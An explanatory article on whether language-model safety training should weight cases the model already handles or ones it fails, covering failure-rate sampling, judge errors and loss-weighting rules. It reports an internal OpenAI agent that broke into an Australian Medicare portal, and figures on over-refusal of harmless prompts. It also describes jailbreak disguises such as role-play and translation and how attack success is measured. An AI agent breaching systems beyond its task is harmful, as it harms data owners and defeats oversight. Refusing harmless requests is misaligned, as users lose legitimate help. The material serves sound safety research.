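# Should safety training emphasize the cases a model already handles or the ones it fails?

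## What safety training is and what it means to emphasize a case

Safety training is the part of a language model's training that makes it less likely to give harmful responses. It comes after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further on examples of how it should respond, and they have to decide which examples to spend most of their effort on.

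A prompt's failure rate is the share of the model's sampled responses to it that a judge (a person or another model) labels harmful. Suppose a model has a failure rate of 0.1% on a request for instructions to make a nerve agent and about 50% on a request to write a phishing email. Training focuses on the phishing request because it fails far more often, and lowers its failure rate to 10%, but the nerve-agent request's failure rate rises to 1%. The average failure rate over the two requests falls from about 25% to 5.5%, while the model gives nerve-agent instructions ten times as often as before.

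### Four ways to train

Refusal training, the simplest method, uses harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary requests and helpful answers. Each update makes the model more likely to produce the paired text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The dataset can be very small. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, used 80 harmful requests, which shared eight short refusals, and 80 harmless instructions with answers from GPT-4o. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training data and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. "Refusal training" describes a goal more than an algorithm. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught refusal by imitation, by imitation of written-out reasoning, and by training on preferences. OpenAI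 used refusal training for o3 but switched for GPT-5 Thinking to what *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls safe-completions, which aim for a safe answer rather than a yes-or-no decision about the request.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which gives a preference pair. A separate reward model learns from these pairs to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. The language model then writes responses, and each update makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that imitation fine-tuning pushes the model token by token toward one particular text, while RLHF works on the whole response and also supplies examples of what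 to avoid.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same preference pairs but needs no reward model, and the model generates no responses during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that an ordinary classification loss on the pairs is enough. Each update raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The update is large when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order and small when it ranks them correctly, so DPO gives more weight to failed cases by default. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

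In adversarial training, developers search for a model's failures and train on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to catch story continuations in which a character gets hurt. They paid contractors to write continuations with injuries that the classifier would pass as safe, then retrained it on the results. This differs from ordinary supervised training only in where the examples come from.

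### Loss, gradient and four meanings of emphasis

All of these methods train a model by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the target in a training example. (In RLHF, the loss is roughly the negative of the reward.) The gradient of the loss gives how fast and in which direction the loss would change if each adjustable number in the model increased slightly. An update moves all of these numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss over a batch of examples.

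Examples therefore affect the model unequally even when nobody weights them. For simplicity, this example treats the choice to refuse or comply as a single token. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token. That is about 0.001 for the nerve-agent request and 0.69 for the phishing request, and the gradient is also several hundred times smaller for the nerve-agent request. Plain imitation already emphasizes failed cases, and developers choose whether to increase or reduce that emphasis.

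They can do either by selecting which examples go into the training set, or by keeping every example and multiplying its loss by a weight. Ziegler and colleagues used selection when they had GPT-3 paraphrase the contractors' snippets and discarded every paraphrase the classifier already caught. A weight of five has about the same effect as five copies of an example. Ziegler and colleagues used copies to make up for a shortage of injurious snippets, repeating them up to five times.

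Training can also emphasize some cases by introducing them earlier. *Which Samples Should be Learned First* (Zhou and Wu, 2021), a study of easy and hard examples across machine learning, describes self-paced learning, which gives hard examples a weight of zero at the start and includes more of them as a threshold rises. The model may have trained on every example by the end, but it has trained longest on the ones it found easy.

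When the model writes its own responses during training, as in RLHF, developers can also sample more responses to some prompts than to others. With eight responses per prompt, the chance that at least one is harmful is over 99% for the phishing request and under 1% for the nerve-agent request. Nearly every batch of responses to the nerve-agent request would therefore contain only correct refusals, with no example of the behavior the developers want to remove. Sampling a thousand responses to that request would raise the chance of at least one harmful response to about 63%.

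These choices can work against each other. For example, a team can fill a dataset with cases the model fails and then train with a loss that gives those cases less weight.

### Rare prompts and rare responses

A handled case is a prompt or preference pair that the model usually gets right, and a failed case is one that it often gets wrong. There is no standard threshold for "usually" or "often", and finer difficulty scores need cutoffs too. The nerve-agent request counts as handled whether the threshold is a failure rate of 50%, 5% or 1%.

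Testing would rarely correct this. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which measured how often the verdict on a prompt changes from one sampled response to the next, recommends at least three responses per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. That standard is sensible for prompts near the borderline, but ten responses miss a one-in-1,000 failure 99% of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

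Failures of this sort are rare responses, meaning harmful responses that a model gives only occasionally to a prompt it usually handles. A rare prompt is an input that seldom occurs in the training or test data. A model may fail on a rare prompt every time without anyone knowing, because nobody has tried it. Ziegler and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they explain that ordinary training may leave some catastrophic failures uncorrected because the input is unlike the training data or because the failure has a low probability. Testers find rare prompts by writing more varied prompts, and rare responses by sending the same prompt repeatedly. Rare prompts and rare responses together make up the tail, which matters most where the harm would be severe.

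In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, with no adversarial rewording, to each of five small open models 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 samples per request, 74.0% of the requests had drawn at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The judge probably mislabeled some of the extra responses as harmful, since it had 10,000 chances to err on each request, and larger models may do better. Still, rare harmful responses are clearly spread across many prompts. Angell and colleagues point out that a model that fails once in a million queries and gets a million queries a day will fail about once a day.

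An agent can do harm by acting as well as by answering. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending hacked into an Australian Medicare data portal, and that OpenAI documented the breach only after reviewing "billions" of runs. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so blaming the breach on any particular choice of training emphasis would be a mistake.

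### Attack success and over-refusal

Adversarial tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful response. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form, in which a request counts as a success if any of up to K attempts works. The score then depends heavily on K, even if the attack itself is no better. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 90 independent attempts will work about 60% of the time.

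The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge. In the same experiments, an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong scored 96.0% when the judge only checked that the response contained no stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% when the judge was a language model that rated how specific and convincing the response was. The researchers read 50 of one target model's responses and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. A drop in attack success after training can therefore come from a change in the wording of responses, and two published rates are hard to compare unless they use the same number of attempts and the same judge.

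Over-refusal, the opposite error, is refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, gives the example "how to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Safety training can make over-refusal much worse. *UpSafe°C* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning raised outright refusals of difficult but harmless prompts from 26.23% to 39.88% on one benchmark and from 2.90% to 12.20% on another. A model that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero, so refusal datasets also include harmless requests.

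### The short case for each side

Failed cases carry the most information about what is wrong with a model. Training on another copy of a request the model already refuses with near certainty teaches it almost nothing and uses computing time that could have gone to a real error. Zhou and Wu argue on theoretical grounds that a training set with too many easy examples yields a model that is too simple, and that giving the hard examples more weight corrects for this. Safety data probably contain too many easy examples once a model refuses most harmful requests.

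An example the model keeps getting "wrong" may be mislabeled, in which case giving it extra weight trains the mistake into the model. For this reason, Zhou and Wu conclude from earlier studies that favoring easy examples works better when many labels are wrong. The data from Ziegler and colleagues suggest how unreliable labels can be near the boundary of what counts as injurious. Contractors were supposed to submit only snippets they believed were injurious, yet labelers marked just 46% of the hand-written snippets in the training set as injurious. People presumably disagree much less about the cases a model finds easy.

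Training on handled cases also helps preserve existing behavior. A model uses the same parameters for all its behavior, so an update that fixes one response can disrupt others. If a training run contains only failed cases, nothing in it penalizes the model when it stops refusing harmful requests or starts refusing harmless ones. Ziegler and colleagues kept most of their original data in the training set when they added adversarial examples, and performance on ordinary inputs did not suffer.

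In Zhou and Wu's analysis, the right emphasis depends on the mix of difficulty in the training set. Sometimes it is best to emphasize cases of medium difficulty, or both the easiest and the hardest. Most of the weighting schemes they review come from image recognition, so it is uncertain how far their conclusions apply to safety training.

Neither argument helps much with the nerve-agent request. A rule that favors failed cases would leave it out, because the model responds harmfully only 0.1% of the time, which is below any likely threshold for failure. A rule that favors handled cases would include it, but training would mostly repeat the 999 refusals, and the one harmful response would be included only if somebody sampled enough responses to find it.

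## Finding the cases a model fails and the reason for each failure

The most direct way to find failed cases is to send the model each prompt many times and count the harmful responses. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, did this with 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in role-play or a hypothetical story to get past a model's refusals. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Three judge models labeled each response, and it counted as harmful if at least two judges labeled it harmful. A prompt's failure rate is the fraction of its 64 responses that were harmful.

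Finding the prompts that one model fails takes 320,000 responses and 960,000 judge labels, and the result holds only for that model, those sampling settings and those judges. Llama-3-8B-Instruct never responded harmfully to 2,607 prompts, always did to 5 and sometimes did to 2,388. Gupta and colleagues trained only on prompts the model sometimes failed, because their method needs at least one harmful response to show a problem and one safe response to imitate.

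### What a clean sample proves

A prompt that produces no harmful responses in 64 samples may still have a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is r, the chance that 64 independent responses are all safe is (1 − r)^64. Setting this equal to 5% gives r = 1 − 0.05^(1/64), or about 4.6%. At 95% confidence, 64 safe responses therefore rule out only failure rates above 4.6%, and five safe responses rule out only rates above 45%.

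A single failure is not very informative either. Among the easier half of the 2,388 prompts that failed sometimes, 39% failed exactly once. One failure in 64 tries is compatible with any true failure rate from about 0.04% to 8.4%. A prompt that fails once in 64 tries on average would show no failures in 64 tries about 37% of the time, so whether such a prompt enters the training pool is largely luck.

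Sampling a few responses per prompt can be enough to estimate a model's average failure rate but miss many of the prompts it fails on. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to two small models five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run. For one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, the average failure rate was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second, but the number of prompts with at least one harmful response rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no harmful responses in the first run, 790 had at least one in the second.

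Testers can find more of these hidden failures by checking prompts similar to the known ones. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the clean prompts by how similar each was to its five closest failed prompts. The top tenth of that ranking held 2.4 times as many of Qwen's hidden failures as a random tenth would. A trained predictor did slightly better, at 2.54 times, but about three-quarters of the hidden failures were still outside its top tenth. A rare prompt that resembles nothing else in the test set would probably rank low under either method.

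### Four other difficulty scores

Researchers who work with preference pairs often score difficulty without sampling many responses. The simplest score is the model's current loss on the pair. In DPO this depends on the ranking probability p, the probability the model assigns to the labeled order of the two responses:

$$p = \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

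Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, y_w and y_l are the better and worse responses to the prompt x, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is −log p, which is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses essentially the same comparison without σ, and treats pairs with a smaller gap as harder.

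Training already computes the current loss for the examples in each batch, so using it there adds little computation. Keeping the loss up to date for the whole dataset takes extra passes, because the model changes with every update. The loss is also noisy. Zhou, Wang and Bilmes found in *Curriculum Learning by Dynamic Instance Hardness* that an image classifier's loss on one example can swing widely between consecutive passes through the data, and that a running average is much steadier. Memorization is a more serious problem, because a model that has memorized a hard example has a low loss on it.

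*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a pair's learned step as the earliest training step after which the model keeps preferring the better response by a set margin, which corresponds to a p of about 0.6. This measure avoids relying on one moment in training. The paper scores only pairs that the model does not train on, so the order of the training data does not decide which pairs look easy. Computing the learned step requires rescoring every pair after every update, and a pair that the model never learns has no learned step.

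Held-out loss takes less compute. Gao and colleagues split the data in half at random, trained a model on each half, and used each model to compute the loss on the half it had not seen. They did this three times, training six models in all, and averaged the three losses for each pair. This takes roughly as much compute as three full training runs. Memorizing a pair cannot lower its score, but a wrong label or a shortage of similar examples in the other half raises it.

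Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, compare the model's own response with the two responses in the pair. They convert all three into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and compute

$$m = \cos(\text{model, safe}) - \cos(\text{model, harmful})$$

where each cosine is near 1 if the two texts are similar. A large positive margin marks an easy pair, and a small or negative one marks a hard pair. This costs one response per prompt and three embeddings. With only one response, though, the nerve-agent request would look easy 999 times in 1,000. The encoder also reads at most 256 tokens of a response that can run to 512, so it could miss instructions that follow a long disclaimer. Kumar and colleagues expect this to matter little because the safety-relevant content usually comes early.

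### How far the scores agree

Learned step and held-out loss give almost the same ranking. Across four models, Gao and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. In image classification, *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) also found strong agreement among loss, learned step and held-out scores, but late in the training of one network, training loss no longer correlated with the others, as memorization would produce.

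These correlations use scores averaged over several runs, and most developers will have fewer runs. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers 40 times and found that scores vary between runs, generally more for hard examples than for easy ones. Splitting the data into an easy and a hard half is less reliable with one run than with five, and even when they averaged five runs, a second set of five put 5–20% of the examples in the other half.

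Scores that don't depend on the model being trained agree much less with the held-out loss. Gao and colleagues checked response length and the gap between the ratings that a reward model or GPT-4 gave the two responses, and found that both overlapped heavily between easy, medium and hard pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses the rating gap to define difficulty, because the ratings already come with the dataset. About half the pairs in the two datasets it examines have a gap below one point. A pair can be hard by rating gap but easy by held-out loss, so the two papers' results about "hard pairs" may not concern the same pairs.

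It is less clear how well any of these scores predicts a sampled failure rate on harmful requests. Gao and colleagues used general-purpose preference data, and there is good reason to expect a difference, because a loss on a pair compares only two fixed texts. The model may strongly prefer the refusal to the harmful response in the pair and still write some other harmful response one time in fifty.

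### Five causes of failure

A high difficulty score shows that the model does badly on a case, but the remedy depends on the cause.

A model sometimes fails a case because the label is wrong. Kumar and colleagues ran a judge over two widely used preference datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the responses marked as better were unsafe, because the label only meant that a response was the safer of the two. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the responses marked as worse were safe, because the label reflected helpfulness. One response marked as worse was a refusal to provide Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. A model that correctly ranks that refusal first is scored as failing the pair.

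Developers can check for wrong labels by having people relabel the cases scored as hardest without seeing the original labels. If a mislabeled pair has one safe response and one harmful one, swapping the labels fixes it. If both responses are safe or both are harmful, the pair is of little use for teaching refusal, and developers should discard it. After filtering, Kumar and colleagues kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

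Gao and colleagues tried a quicker test, flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of one dataset. This did not help, and they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. But the test can miss many wrong labels. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, flipping all of them would leave three-quarters wrong. Gao and colleagues also judged two of the three hardest pairs in the dataset to be mislabeled.

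An ambiguous request can look like a mislabeled one until several people label it independently. The label is wrong if they agree with each other but not with the dataset. If careful annotators using the same written policy still disagree, the policy doesn't determine the answer, and more training on either answer would teach the model one annotator's opinion. Developers should clarify the policy and relabel the case to match, or leave it out until they do. They can also write a target response that is safe under either reading, such as general information without operational detail.

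Other cases have a clear, correct label but require a distinction the model cannot yet make. Researchers can test for this by training a larger model on the same data and checking whether it learns the case. Gao and colleagues did a version of this with Qwen-2.5 models, adding pairs from easy to hard. Performance peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. They found correctly labeled pairs near the 60% mark for a 7-billion-parameter model that involved adding an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino.

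This is fairly good evidence that larger models can use harder data, but it does not show that any particular pair is too hard for a smaller model. If a case is too hard, developers can postpone it until they have a more capable model. Postponing is a poor remedy when the harm is severe, and the smaller model would need some other protection, such as a separate filter on its outputs.

Thin coverage means the model could learn the distinction but has seen too few examples. Kumar and colleagues sorted their training and test prompts by type of harm. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data had a combined failure rate of 29.7% after standard DPO, compared with 16.5% for the rest. Malware and cyberattacks, for example, made up 2.1% of training prompts and had a failure rate of 24.2%.

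Coverage cannot fully explain the failures. The child sexual abuse category made up 0.9% of training prompts and had a failure rate of zero, while the "not clearly harmful" category made up 10.6% and had the highest failure rate, 51.8%. Ambiguity is a likelier explanation for the 51.8% rate. Counting similar training examples is therefore only a first check. A stronger test is to add correct examples of the same kind, retrain, and measure the failure rate on new prompts of that kind. If the rate falls, the remedy is more such data; if it doesn't, limited capacity becomes a more likely cause.

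A deliberate attack is the easiest cause to identify. Developers can remove the disguise, such as role-play, translation or an odd string of characters, and send the plain request. If the model refuses the plain request but answers the disguised one, the disguise caused the failure. Developers can then add both harmful and harmless requests in that disguise to the training data, since Gupta and colleagues found that training on the harmful requests alone made models refuse most similar harmless ones.

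### Frequency and severity

None of these scores measures how much damage a harmful response would do. Gupta and colleagues suggest that future definitions of hardness include severity. One simple way to include it is to multiply the failure rate by the estimated harm of each harmful response. The harm figures below are invented and use a scale where a phishing email counts as 1.

| Request | Failure rate | Harm per harmful response | Rate × harm |
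|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Working malware | 5% | 50 | 2.5 |
| Nerve-agent instructions | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |

Ranking by failure rate puts the phishing email first and the nerve agent last, and ranking by failure rate times harm reverses the order. The nerve agent stays ahead of the phishing email as long as its harm is more than 500 times as great. This product is the expected harm per request, so how often people send each request matters too. If people sent a thousand phishing requests for every nerve-agent request, phishing would again rank first, with 500 units of expected harm against 10. A developer might still put the nerve agent first, believing that no number of phishing emails is as bad as a mass-casualty attack.

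The calculation also breaks down if the measured failure rate is zero, as it usually would be for the nerve-agent request after 64 samples. It is more useful for deciding where to sample next, with the measured rate replaced by the highest rate consistent with the data. For the nerve-agent request, that rate is 4.6%, which gives a product of about 460. The phishing request, with 32 failures in 64 samples, has an upper limit near 61% and a product of about 0.6, so the next few thousand samples should go to the nerve-agent request.

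Automated judges may not help much in estimating harm. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their judge with a person on 200 responses. The judge and the person agreed 80% of the time on whether a response was a failure, but only 49% of the time when the researchers mapped the judge's labels onto a three-level severity scale. They had not designed the labels to measure severity, so a judge built for that could do better.

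### What judge errors do to the hardest cases

Judges both raise false alarms and miss harms, and the more common error varies between studies. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared a judge with human labels on 500 responses and found 43 false alarms and 3 missed harms. In all 43 false alarms, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless related content, such as why the request was dangerous. Kumar and colleagues used a different judge and found the reverse, with 13 missed harms and 1 false alarm in 200 responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that in 26 of 270 responses, the judge missed subtle harms that human experts caught.

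Repeated false alarms do the most damage at the top of the difficulty ranking. If a model refuses a prompt in a style that the judge mistakes for compliance, nearly all of its 64 responses will count as harmful and the prompt will appear to be among the hardest. In the data from Gupta and colleagues, only 120 of the 5,000 prompts had a failure rate of 80% or more on the 8-billion-parameter model. A judge that made this mistake on 1% of prompts would add 50 false entries to a group of that size. Training would then push the model away from good refusals. A majority vote among three judges helps, but it helps less the more often they make the same mistake.

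Random false alarms mostly affect prompts with failure rates near zero. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses at random, then 47% of the prompts the model always answers safely would have at least one flagged response in 64. Some prompts recorded as failing once would therefore never have failed. The problem grows with the number of samples, and finding rare failures requires many of them.

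*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to adversarial attacks and found the judges only slightly better than chance on average. That result overstates how bad judges are in general, because the researchers labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. But a developer looking for failures works with the same kind of flagged responses. The study also found that evaluations became more reliable when they required several flagged responses for each request. That rule could discard a rare failure that appears only once in thousands of samples, so a person should read single flags whenever the potential harm is severe.

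Missed harms are harder to correct than false alarms. A false alarm puts a case on the list of failures, where someone may notice the error. If the judge misses every harmful response to a prompt, that prompt gets a failure rate of zero and drops out of the training pool, along with the prompts the model does handle safely. Checking only the prompts with the highest failure rates will never uncover it, so people also need to read a random sample of responses to prompts with no recorded failures, with extra attention to the topics where one harmful response would matter most.

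## How the weighting rules divide the training signal

A weighting rule converts the cases' difficulty scores into shares of the update. The fairest way to compare rules is by the slope of the loss, because the update depends on the slope of the loss rather than its size.

Let z be the model's score in favor of the right answer (the logit), so that p = σ(z). For a preference pair, p is the ranking probability and z is everything inside σ in the DPO formula. For a harmful request, again treating the choice to refuse or comply as one token, p is the probability of refusing. A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. The ordinary loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, and its slope in p is −1/p. Multiplying the two gives the slope in z:

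$$\frac{dL}{dz} = -\frac{1}{p}\cdot p(1-p) = -(1-p)$$

The minus sign means that training pushes the logit z up, and the weight, 1 − p, is the strength of that push. The weight is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.95 at p = 0.05.

### Rules that favor failed cases

Boosting, which dates from the 1990s, trains a series of simple classifiers and combines their votes. After each round it multiplies the weight of every example the latest classifier got wrong. In AdaBoost, the best-known version, the multiplier is (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the classifier's weighted error rate. With an error rate of 20% the multiplier is 4, so an example that five such classifiers in a row get wrong, as can easily happen if it is mislabeled, ends up with 1,024 times the weight of one they all get right.

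Hard-example mining drops the easy examples. It comes from object detection, where nearly every region of an image is background. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces it to face detectors of the mid-1990s, whose developers trained a detector, added its false alarms to the training set and trained again. At every update, the online version computes the loss on about 4,000 candidate regions from two images and updates the model on only the 128 with the highest loss. The weight on the logit is still 1 − p for those regions and zero for the rest. For one network, online mining raised the standard accuracy score by 2.4 points over the usual sampling.

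Overlapping regions tend to have similar losses, so Shrivastava and colleagues kept only the highest-loss region in each overlapping set. Without a similar step, safety training could fill a batch of hard prompts with a hundred rewordings of one jailbreak. They also point out that if training neglects a class, the loss on that class rises until the method selects it again. This partly answers the worry that training on failures erases good behavior, but it works only if training keeps rescoring the whole pool, rather than using a set of failed cases picked once at the start.

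Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept every example and shrank the easy ones:

$$L = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

With γ = 0 this is cross-entropy, and a larger γ shrinks easy examples more. By the product rule, the slope in p is γ(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p − (1 − p)^γ/p. Multiplying by p(1 − p) and dropping the sign gives the weight on the logit:

$$(1-p)^{\gamma}\left[(1-p) - \gamma p\ln p\right]$$

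At γ = 2, the value that worked best, the weight at p = 0.9 falls from 0.1 to 0.003. At p = 0.05 it rises slightly, from 0.95 to 1.13, because raising p also shrinks the factor in front. Average precision, the accuracy score for detectors, was 31.1 with class-balanced cross-entropy, 34.0 with focal loss at γ = 2, and 32.2 at γ = 5. With a larger network, focal loss reached 36.0 and the best version of online hard-example mining reached 32.8. Detection suits this weighting because each image has around 100,000 candidate locations and very few objects.

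Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the weight of examples with large errors in case they are outliers. Focal loss is therefore sensitive to wrong labels. Zhou and Wu describe a later rule, GHM, which still emphasizes hard examples but reduces the weight of the very hardest to limit the effect of wrong labels.

Focal loss also gives very little weight to rare failures, even as they become more common. If the failure rate on the nerve-agent request rises from 0.1% to 1%, p drops from 0.999 to 0.99. Under cross-entropy, the request's weight rises to 0.01, one-fiftieth of the weight of the phishing request at p = 0.5. Under focal loss with γ = 2, it rises to 0.000003, about one hundred-thousandth of the phishing request's weight. The model would have to fail on the nerve-agent request often before training corrected it strongly.

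### Rules that favor handled cases

Self-paced learning selects examples by loss, like hard-example mining, but keeps the low ones. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, gave each example a switch v that is either 0 or 1, and chose the switches together with the model's parameters θ:

$$\min_{\theta,\,v}\; r(\theta) + \sum_i v_i L_i(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i v_i$$

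Here r is a penalty on large parameters. Including an example adds its loss to the total and subtracts 1/K, so it lowers the total only if the loss is below 1/K. The procedure starts with a threshold that admits more than half the examples, then raises the threshold by a factor of 1.3 each round until all of them are included. With a threshold of 1, it admits examples with p above 0.37. An example at p = 0.05 has a loss of 3.0, so the procedure would not admit it for five more rounds unless training on the easier examples lowered its loss in the meantime.

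According to *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020), training on easy data early is meant to guide the model toward a better solution and to keep noisy data from interfering. The clearest gain in Kumar, Packer and Koller's original experiments came from guiding the model. In classifying DNA sequences, they found little difference for four of five proteins. For the fifth, where ordinary training tended to get stuck in a poor solution, the test error fell from 35.4% to 30.8%. In safety training, delaying a severe example would not help much if it shares little with the easy ones.

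FocalPO adapts focal loss to preference pairs with the emphasis reversed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, multiply the DPO loss by p^γ, which shrinks the pairs a model ranks wrongly, and they report better chat-benchmark scores than DPO. The loss and its weight on the logit are

$$L = -p^{\gamma}\ln p \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-p)\,p^{\gamma}(1+\gamma\ln p)$$

We derive the weight with the same steps as before. The slope in p is −p^(γ−1)(1 + γ ln p), and multiplying it by p(1 − p) gives the negative of the expression above.

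The last factor turns negative when p falls below e^(−1/γ). Below that point, training pushes the model further toward the wrong order, because the loss approaches zero as the model becomes certain of either order. At γ = 0.05, the value Liu and colleagues used, the turning point is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. With the β of 0.01 that they used for the Mistral model, a pair would get there only if the difference between its two log-ratios reached −2,000, so the problem should hardly ever arise. At γ = 1, the turning point is 0.37, and training would worsen the ranking of every pair that the model ranks wrongly with moderate confidence.

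This sign change is a side effect of a simplification. Liu and colleagues started with the factor (1 − p)^(−γ), found that it often produced invalid gradients, and replaced it with p^γ. The original factor gives a weight of (1 − p)^(−γ)[(1 − p) + γp ln p], which is never negative for γ between 0 and 1. Because of the sign change, raising γ alone is not a good way to get stronger down-weighting.

At γ = 0.05, FocalPO still favors failed cases, though less than DPO does, so it is also a milder change than its description suggests. Its weight peaks near p = 0.1, on pairs that the model gets wrong with 90% confidence. The weight is 0.70 at p = 0.05, 0.47 at p = 0.5, and 0.01 at p = 0.99.

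### Rules that target the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss within the worst fraction α of cases. An equivalent definition shows how it works as a weighting rule:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}[qL] \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le q \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\;\; \mathbb{E}[q]=1$$

CVaR is the largest weighted average loss possible when the weights q average 1 and none exceeds 1/α. This maximum puts a weight of 1/α on the worst cases and zero on the rest. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and at α = 0.02, each of the worst 2% of cases gets a weight of 50. Which cases are in that 2% depends on what counts as a case. If each prompt is a case, the nerve-agent request falls outside the worst 2% because its loss is low, but if each sampled response is a case, the one harmful answer in a thousand can fall inside. Researchers have used CVaR to train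 language models.

CVaR also magnifies errors in the labels. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) analyzed learning from comparisons when an adversary can flip some of them. Their upper bound on the total shortfall from the best possible policy includes an ordinary uncertainty term that grows as 1/√α and a flipped-label term that grows as 1/α. Going from the average (α = 1) to the worst 1% (α = 0.01) multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 100, though the actual damage could be smaller than the bound.

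They reduce the damage by giving less weight to comparisons in directions where the reward estimate is still poor, and they set the weight before seeing the label. This consistently lowered the shortfall in their simulations. In safety data, though, a rare severe prompt is likely to lie in one of these directions, so the method could reduce its weight too.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the average loss of the worst group:

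$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \mathbb{E}[L \mid \text{group } g]$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train a model by keeping a weight for each group. After each batch, the algorithm increases the weights of high-loss groups exponentially with their loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model with a step scaled by the group's weight. This adds less than 5% to the training time. The developer has to define the groups beforehand. In safety training, the groups could be types of harm, languages or styles of attack.

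### Ten thousand examples under each rule

Suppose a training set has 9,000 examples at p = 0.99, 800 at p = 0.9 and 150 at p = 0.5. Another 40 have wrong labels that the model rightly disagrees with, so p = 0.05. The last 10 are correctly labeled examples of rare, severe requests that the model usually fails, also at p = 0.05. Each row's share of the training signal is its number of examples times the weight on the logit, divided by the sum of these products over all rows.

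| Examples | p | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 2 | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | Self-paced, loss below 1 | Hardest 200 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 easy | 0.99 | 30.8% | 0.03% | 32.8% | 36.7% | 0% |
| 800 fairly easy | 0.9 | 27.4% | 2.2% | 28.9% | 32.7% | 0% |
| 150 borderline | 0.5 | 25.6% | 43.2% | 25.5% | 30.6% | 61.2% |
| 40 mislabeled | 0.05 | 13.0% | 43.6% | 10.2% | 0% | 31.0% |
| 10 severe | 0.05 | 3.2% | 10.9% | 2.5% | 0% | 7.8% |

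The last column applies to both hard-example mining with a quota of 200 and CVaR at α = 0.02. CVaR at that level is 1.27, while the average loss over the whole set is 0.043. These shares only roughly indicate how the model will change, because the updates from different examples can reinforce or cancel each other.

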